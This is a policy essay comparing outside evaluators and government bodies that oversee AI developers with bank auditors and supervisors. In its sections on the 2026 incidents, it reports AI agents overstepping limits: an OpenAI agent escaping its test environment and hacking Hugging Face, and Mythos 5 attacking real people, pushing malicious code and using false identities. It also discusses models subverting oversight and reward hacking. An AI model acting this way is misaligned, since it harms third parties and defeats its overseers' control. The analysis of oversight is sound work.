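Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can redact non-public information in them. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any of its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic can also end the arrangement. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

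These terms are better than the previous ones, which let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under those older terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and saw only Anthropic's internal report, not the systems behind it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reader cannot tell whether they wrote more cautiously because they knew a veto was possible.

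### What METR has found so far

METR had publicly criticised Anthropic before METR had employee-like access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research (the use of AI to develop better AI) in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, given problems with its sample and the wording of its questions.

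METR published two reports on the same subject on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

The reviewers had read a private version of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below 2 times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup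 of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report.

A year's worth of research takes six months at a factor of 2 and about three days longer at 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate but not very informative, and METR suggested that readers would have learned more from "roughly two". Outsiders need access to find this kind of problem, because nothing in the public version would have looked wrong.

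The second report was METR's own assessment. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic's pace of improving its models on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled. Readers cannot check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

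Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of how a company doubled its pace might help a competitor do the same. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the conclusions depend on METR's judgement as well as on the facts.

Shareholders do not see a bank auditor's working papers either, but they can rely on the auditor's licence, binding auditing standards and the possibility of suing a careless auditor. METR's readers have none of these protections, so they need to see the evidence more than shareholders do.

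### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Together they are to evaluate the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue the aims OpenAI intends), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI's protocols also cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest.

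Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is the longer of the two pilots whose length is public. Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. For example, a model that helps prepare training data for its successor might quietly change the data to make the successor harder to monitor.

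Apollo will examine four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to behave this way, whether tests can bring the behaviour out, whether it occurs in the models that OpenAI uses internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Transluce has a narrower task and less time. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. They want to find out how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Like a bank supervisor assessing internal audit, Transluce will mainly be evaluating the company's own checks.

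Payment may differ among the four. METR's rule against taking money from AI companies applies here too. Apollo Research argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and older industries.

Critics have focused on access. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outsiders, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company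 is retreating from it. He hopes the pilot will instead be a step towards fuller access.

Apollo has also complained that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so.

The public knows about these limits because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". That right is valuable because a report of "no subversion found" would mean little to readers who did not know where Apollo had been unable to look. But the complaint has no other consequence. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and a listed company without a clean opinion can expect trouble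 with its investors and lenders. OpenAI faces no comparable penalty if Apollo's findings are inconclusive.

Neither pilot could have run its full length by early December, so the October test of OpenAI's monitoring was still the main evidence about the company from outsiders working on site.

### Bank auditor, bank examiner or neither

The table compares the two arrangements with the external audit of a bank.

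| | Bank's external auditor | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The law usually requires an audit | Anthropic's own commitment | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Licensing | Auditors need a licence or registration | No licence exists for this work | No licence exists for this work |
| Liability | Clients, and sometimes investors, can sue; some countries cap the damages | No special regime, only general law and the contract | No special regime, only general law and the contract |
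| Standards | Binding auditing standards, with inspections by a public authority | METR's own methods | Each assessor's own methods, within the agreed scope |
| Rotation | Varies; Germany makes listed companies change firm at least every ten years | No professional rule | No professional rule; at least two of the pilots are short |
| Duty to report to an authority | Yes in some countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland | No equivalent professional duty | No equivalent professional duty |
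| Safe harbour | Yes in some countries, including the United Kingdom | No equivalent professional protection | No equivalent professional protection |
| Who pays | The bank | Mainly METR's donors; Anthropic provides access and free tokens | METR takes no fee; Apollo favours paid evaluation |
| Control over what the outsider publishes | The bank cannot edit the opinion | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
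| Who can end the arrangement | Shareholders or the audit committee, within legal limits | Anthropic | OpenAI, for example by not extending a pilot |

Some laws now require or encourage outside evaluation of AI models, but they have not created a profession with rules like an auditor's. Unlike British bank auditors, evaluators have neither a duty to report nor the safe harbour that should accompany it. If an evaluator inside an AI company found that the company had hidden a serious incident, the evaluator's duties would depend mostly on the contract. Publishing might not help, because the company could regard the details as confidential.

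Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors describes the evaluators' access well. Examiners at the largest banks work on site, read internal documents and get to know the staff. But a bank must let examiners in, and it takes their findings seriously because their agency can issue orders and fines, as the OCC did with Citigroup. If METR thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold, it can write a report but cannot issue orders or fines.

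A published report puts some pressure on a company, because customers, investors and legislators can read it and employees can ask their managers about it. But the company can decide that the criticism is tolerable.

"Auditor" is closer, because an auditor cannot give orders either and influences others mainly by publishing an opinion. But it is also too strong a word. People who hear that someone has audited a company will probably assume that the auditor is licensed, follows agreed standards and has checked the company's claims against a known set of rules, and none of this is true here.

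KPMG's special audit of Wirecard may be the closest parallel. Wirecard invited KPMG to answer specific questions, and KPMG reported publicly that important evidence was missing. METR similarly disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. But KPMG had not received the records it needed, while METR had seen the evidence and could not show it to anyone else. The cases also differ in that Wirecard paid KPMG.

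In the invented example of a bank with 100 faults in its controls, METR would be the examiner who tests independently but cannot give orders. Evaluators at AI companies should therefore be more useful for finding problems than for getting them fixed. The regulatory triangle would need a public authority to order the fixes.

### Proposals for an audit profession

Several people want to give evaluators the institutions that auditors already have. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account. Accountability also depended heavily on how governments and industry designed the system around audits, including who gets access and what happens after an audit.

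The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) published the most detailed plan for frontier AI in January 2026. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits but does not conduct them, and its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, the auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

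The four proposed AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as the better outside tests of the time did. At higher levels, auditors have more time and access and examine more of the company. At the fourth, verification is continuous and would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, so governments could rely on it in a treaty. AVERI recommended the first level as a starting point for the industry and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

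A stated level on a scale of this kind would help readers of the 2026 reports see at once how the reviews differ. "METR reviewed it" can mean that three people read one internal document or that six people spent weeks inside the company. The two reviews of different sections of Anthropic's August report came out 16 days apart and look alike on METR's website, but the reviewers had very different access.

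METR's work at Anthropic probably involves more access than the first level. It would be hard to place at the fourth, because METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill to remain inside. A company that wanted to deceive its evaluators could ask them to leave, although their departure would itself be a warning.

Licensing and liability would be harder to introduce than levels of assurance. A court can decide whether an auditor should have written to a bank to confirm a balance because every competent auditor knows that procedure, but there is no comparable agreement on which tests a careful evaluator should run for signs that a model is scheming. If evaluators became liable before the field agreed on such procedures, they might refuse the hardest assignments or write reports too cautious to be useful.

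### Friends, funding and free tokens

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because it is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under such rules.

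METR says in its defence that it discloses such ties, has a policy on conflicts of interest and accepts no money from the companies. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR therefore avoids most of the problem in Switzerland, where banks choose and pay the firms that audit them. The May review also helps METR's case, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written it.

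But METR does depend on Anthropic for access, and without it METR would lose the evidence that makes its reports useful. Six people who spend months working beside Anthropic's risk team may also come to see things as that team does, just as Arndorfer and Minto feared that a bank's risk staff would come to think like its traders. Periodically replacing the people, or the whole organisation, would reduce this danger, but much of what they had learned about the company would be lost, and few organisations could take over.

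Relying on donations also limits how far this arrangement can spread, because putting evaluators in every large developer would require steady funding. Apollo's case for fair pay partly addresses this. A fund that all developers paid into, like the one the IMF wanted for Swiss bank audits, could pay evaluators without making each one dependent on a single client.

### Too few people

METR has worked with five companies on pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Placing a team of six in each would require 30 people, but METR's website lists only 27 technical staff apart from its leaders. Staff placed in the companies would also have no time to develop the tests that METR is best known for.

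Someone at METR, quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, called it and similar organisations "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development". METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around US$71 million in six months. The money should allow it to hire more people, but it has to compete with AI companies looking for the same skills. Banks' risk departments have the same difficulty competing with trading desks for staff.

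Evaluators also need to protect what they learn. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation with six people inside Anthropic and others at OpenAI is an attractive target. Companies can fairly cite this risk when they limit access. Anthropic reduces it by requiring the METR team to use company equipment.

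### Tests that nobody has agreed on

The hardest problem may be that nobody knows exactly what an evaluator should check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. An auditor can check a bank's property loans because accounting rules state how to value them, but AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

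Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave. Financial auditors have not faced this problem, because a bank's loans do not change when an auditor examines them.

An evaluator can still check today whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it waited for the results before release, and whether its monitoring system catches a planted attack. Cotra accepts that such roles are valuable. But a company can follow its own procedures perfectly and have an unsafe model, just as Société Générale's control staff mostly followed theirs while Kerviel's position grew.

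Cotra wants outsiders to behave less like auditors and more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence however they can, and publish as much as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast than company employees do, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also tell a good evaluator from a lenient one, which is difficult when all they see is a verdict. EconoTimes reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

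This approach can be combined with AVERI's more easily than it first appears, because published investigations are a likely source of audit standards. Financial auditors, for example, write directly to a client's bank because the profession learned that the client's own documents are not enough. If three or four teams publish what they looked for inside AI companies and what they missed, later auditors will have a list to start from.

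Redaction is a greater obstacle to Cotra's plan. In September she wrote that anyone who carefully read METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face could interpret it about as well as she could. Outside readers could not do the same with the assessment of Anthropic that METR published six weeks later, because some of the evidence was redacted. The closer evaluators get to a company's most valuable secrets, the less they may be able to publish. A second outside team with the same access, or a government body, could read the redacted evidence and report whether it agreed with METR. More people would then see Anthropic's secrets, but the public would no longer have to rely on the judgement of one small organisation.

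## Government bodies as supervisors of AI developers

A bank supervisor can demand documents, examine a bank on site, order it to correct a fault or stop a line of business and, as a last resort, take away its licence. In December 2026 no public body had all of these powers over AI developers, though the European Union's AI Office came closest. California and New York mainly required developers to send them reports, and the government testing institutes in Britain and the United States depended on developers' cooperation.

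### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, even if the company has no office there. Companies with the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, keep them secure, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

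These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three powers the Office gained on that date. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require a company to obey the Act or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

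A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

None of the three articles lets officials enter a developer's offices as bank examiners do, but they may not need to, because they can demand very wide access remotely. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, this can include a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the examiners did, so that the company can't learn which tests to prepare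 for next time.

This is at least as much access as Anthropic gives METR, and Anthropic cannot withdraw it. The Commission must still protect business secrets, so the public might see no more of the evidence than it does in METR's reports, but the Commission would have read the evidence and has the power to act on it.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety and initial grounds to believe that the company has broken the Act. But the Federal Reserve also had strong powers on paper and was slow to use them at Silicon Valley Bank.

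### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Act does not require every developer of an advanced model to hire outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to doing so. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta refused to sign.

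Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model, in addition to their own tests. The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. A company can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, companies could use this second exception often and in good faith.

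After a release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish what they find. This is a limited version of the safe harbour that Arndorfer and Minto wanted for auditors, but it depends on a company's promise and does not cover an evaluator who passes confidential information to a supervisor.

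The Code lets the company choose its evaluator, as a Swiss bank chooses the firm for its regulatory audit. An expert appointed by the Commission under Article 92 is more like a Swiss mandatary, because the authority chooses the person and sets the task. The EU can therefore use both kinds of outside check, but it will probably rely mostly on company-chosen evaluators, the weaker kind, because appointing experts takes up the Office's time.

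According to its guidelines, the Commission will trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more requests for information. This saves work for a small office. But signatories have only promised to comply, and Wirecard, whose accounts proved false, also cooperated with the panel that examined them.

### The first four months

The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, informal meetings with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for when the dialogues are not enough.

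The AI Office used the mildest of those powers almost at once. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies that have systemic-risk models. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may prove just as useful, since tips uncover more fraud than auditors do. On 1 September the Commission announced that more than 30 companies had received requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step towards a possible formal investigation.

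The Office had two specific incidents to ask about from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Dublin in October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

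A Commission spokesman had gone further on 11 September, when he was asked about the OpenAI incident and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall, but four months is too short to conclude that it never will. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act began to apply to them, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

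The slow start may matter less than a legal dispute over whether the Act covers models during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on SpringLex (2024), excludes models that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it puts them on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing, so the Office would have no jurisdiction over an agent that breaks out during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry into the two companies as a test of that question.

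The Commission can reasonably counter that at least some duties start before release, because companies must notify it once they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. But a duty to notify does not give the Office control over how a company runs its tests. Even if the Office wins the argument, its strongest power is to take a model off the market, which does little about a model that has not been released.

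### California and New York: reports without audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe any outside evaluations.

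California's AI safety law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to US$1 million per violation. Employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can sue, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

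A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 contains no such requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

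The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also omits the outside audit in earlier drafts, along with their whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments cut the maximum penalties from US$10 million to US$1 million for a first violation, and from US$30 million to US$3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

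In some ways New York requires more than California. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened. Large privately held developers must also disclose who owns 5% or more of the company and renew the statement every two years. The reports go to a new office that can write further reporting rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will help pay for this office, as banks often do for their supervisors.

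The new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York. The department closed Signature Bank in March 2023, but it will have far less power over AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its enforcement authority as broad, but according to Wiley, the attorney general seeks the main penalties. The office can impose a penalty of US$1,000 a day on a company that fails to file its ownership statement or correct false information.

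These penalties are small for these companies. A fine of US$1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the US$500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest companies. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be 15 times as large for the smaller developer.

The reporting duty may also not cover some near misses. In New York, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and California's definition is much the same. An incident can also qualify if a catastrophic risk occurs, which normally means serious harm to more than 50 people or over US$1 billion in damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that hacked an outside company without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's did, might meet none of these conditions. Supervisors want to hear about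 near misses because they are a chance to fix a fault before it causes serious harm.

### Licensing the people who check

California returned to outside audits in 2026 by regulating the auditors. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

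The laws do not require any AI developer to commission an audit, and de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that they do not yet subject any model to one. They would be more useful if a later law required audits, because auditors would by then have a register and some common criteria. The 2025 version of SB 53 was meant to create demand for audits first, in the hope that the profession would follow, but California has now started with the profession.

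Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a more ambitious version of this idea, which they called regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm of its choice. Competition should encourage these firms to find cheaper and better methods, but it could equally encourage them to be lenient, since developers can switch firms. The IMF had the same worry about Swiss banks and their auditors. The scheme would therefore depend on the government noticing lenient firms and taking away their licences, and the government would need its own experts to do this.

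The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. The objection about timing has some merit, because auditors cannot yet agree on what to test, and a register might admit people with good paperwork but weak methods.

### Public testers without powers

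The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's technology ministry. It cannot compel a developer to hand over or change a model, but developers cooperate and sometimes give it versions that the public cannot use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models, including one pre-release version, in the role of coding assistants at an AI company.

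Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements. It needs no agreement to test models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several such models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than leading American models.

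A test at the UK institute in July 2026 showed how much such a body can discover, and what can go wrong. The institute ran a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network 122 times with seven models to measure how well AI agents could solve it. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

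The institute then tried to find out why. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the incident mattered beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes replaying the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

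An examiner who read only a company's safety documents could not have discovered this. The finding matters for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning, because a bad excuse in that reasoning may make a model look innocent. The researchers advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

The institute's own choices had made the incident possible. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents open access to the internet. It had thought this risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. The security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped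 everything within about an hour.

A tester who runs a powerful model carelessly can harm strangers, whereas a bank examiner who reads a loan file carelessly may miss a bad loan. A public tester therefore needs good internal controls, and somebody outside has to check them. The institute has since tightened internet access and added monitoring during tests. It also planned to have METR review the incident. Anthropic examined its own model's behaviour in a parallel study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A developer, a public body and an outside evaluator were thus to study the same event, much as in Arndorfer and Minto's regulatory triangle, but they arranged this only after the incident.

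### The powers side by side

The table compares these bodies with a typical bank supervisor.

| Body | Demand information | Examine | Order a correction | Stop a product or activity | Withdraw a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bank supervisor | Yes | Yes, on site | Yes | Yes | Yes, in many countries |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, through access to the model; no general right to enter premises | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market; lawyers dispute its reach before release | Developers need no licence |
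| California's emergency office and attorney general | Only the reports that the law requires | No | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties | No | Developers need no licence |
| New York's new office and attorney general (from 2027) | The reports that the law requires, and more if the office writes new rules | No | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties | No | Developers need no licence |
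| UK AISI | No | With the developer's cooperation | No | No | Developers need no licence |
| US CAISI | No | With the developer's cooperation, or if the model is public | No | No | Developers need no licence |

The two institutes that do the most hands-on testing cannot order developers to do anything, and the American states can seek penalties but do not test models. Only the AI Office can both test and enforce, but as of early December 2026 it had not publicly used its power to evaluate a model.

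### The case for a bank-style supervisor

Unlike the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, a supervisor with legal powers would have guaranteed access and the power to order corrections. It could also compare companies, while an evaluator inside one company may not know whether that company's monitoring is unusually weak. The AI Office has put questions to more than 30 companies and can compare their answers, as bank supervisors do with loan portfolios. If one developer discovers that its agents can escape a certain kind of testing environment, it might not tell its competitors, but a supervisor could warn them without revealing the source.

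In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent supervisor in September 2026. Their bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to US$250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A year-long violation could cost about US$91 million, a serious sum for a mid-sized developer. The penalty would keep growing until the company fixed the violation, whereas a single fine of US$1 million would give it little reason to hurry.

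### Why supervising AI developers is harder

Expertise is the most immediate problem. In 2026, before its powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph describes the team that oversees systemic-risk models as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It helps the Office that few companies develop the most advanced models. If there were ten, the Office would have four safety staff for each. But each company has far more people working on its models, and pays them more.

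The Office can draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60, who advise the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Its members include Miles Brundage of AVERI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. These are good choices, but they come from the same small group of organisations that developers invite in. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo and METR both have agreements with OpenAI. Applying the rule strictly may exclude many of the people who know most about the models, while applying it loosely may make the experts look less independent.

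The same shortage makes it more likely that a supervisor will be captured, or come to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A bank examiner who wants a better-paid job can apply to many banks, but an expert on frontier models has only a handful of likely employers in the industry and would be supervising most of them. Companies can also influence the rules themselves, and both American laws lost their audit requirements before reaching their final form. Capture has affected bank supervision too, so the risk is a stronger reason for waiting periods between jobs and outside reviews of the supervisor than for having no supervisor. A company's own staff and the outsiders it invites in depend on the company more than a supervisor does.

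Bank supervisors can also set a minimum capital ratio, see when a bank falls below it, and act without first proving that its managers were careless. Supervisors of AI developers have no agreed measure of this kind. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations measure how much computing went into a model, not how dangerous it is.

California and New York avoid the problem by requiring large developers to write their own frameworks and penalising those that break them. This gives the supervisor something to check, but it also encourages developers to be vague. Promising to stop training whenever a certain test fails creates a legal risk that a company can avoid by promising "appropriate measures" instead.

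An AI supervisor could do useful work even without one overall measure of risk. In banking, capital figures gave little warning of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. A supervisor could check how many people at an AI company could copy the model weights, and how long the company took to notice an agent outside its testing environment. Some of these figures could become standard measures once a supervisor had collected them from several companies for a few years.

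The hardest gap to close may be companies' internal use of models before release. A bank's main risks are in loans and securities that its supervisor can examine at any time. For AI models in internal use, California and New York only require large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. A model can do a lot in that time, and neither state can order a company to stop using it. The AI Office could try to order a stop, but the company would probably cite the research exemption. If the company's researchers and computers were in the United States, the Office's main leverage would be the company's sales in Europe.

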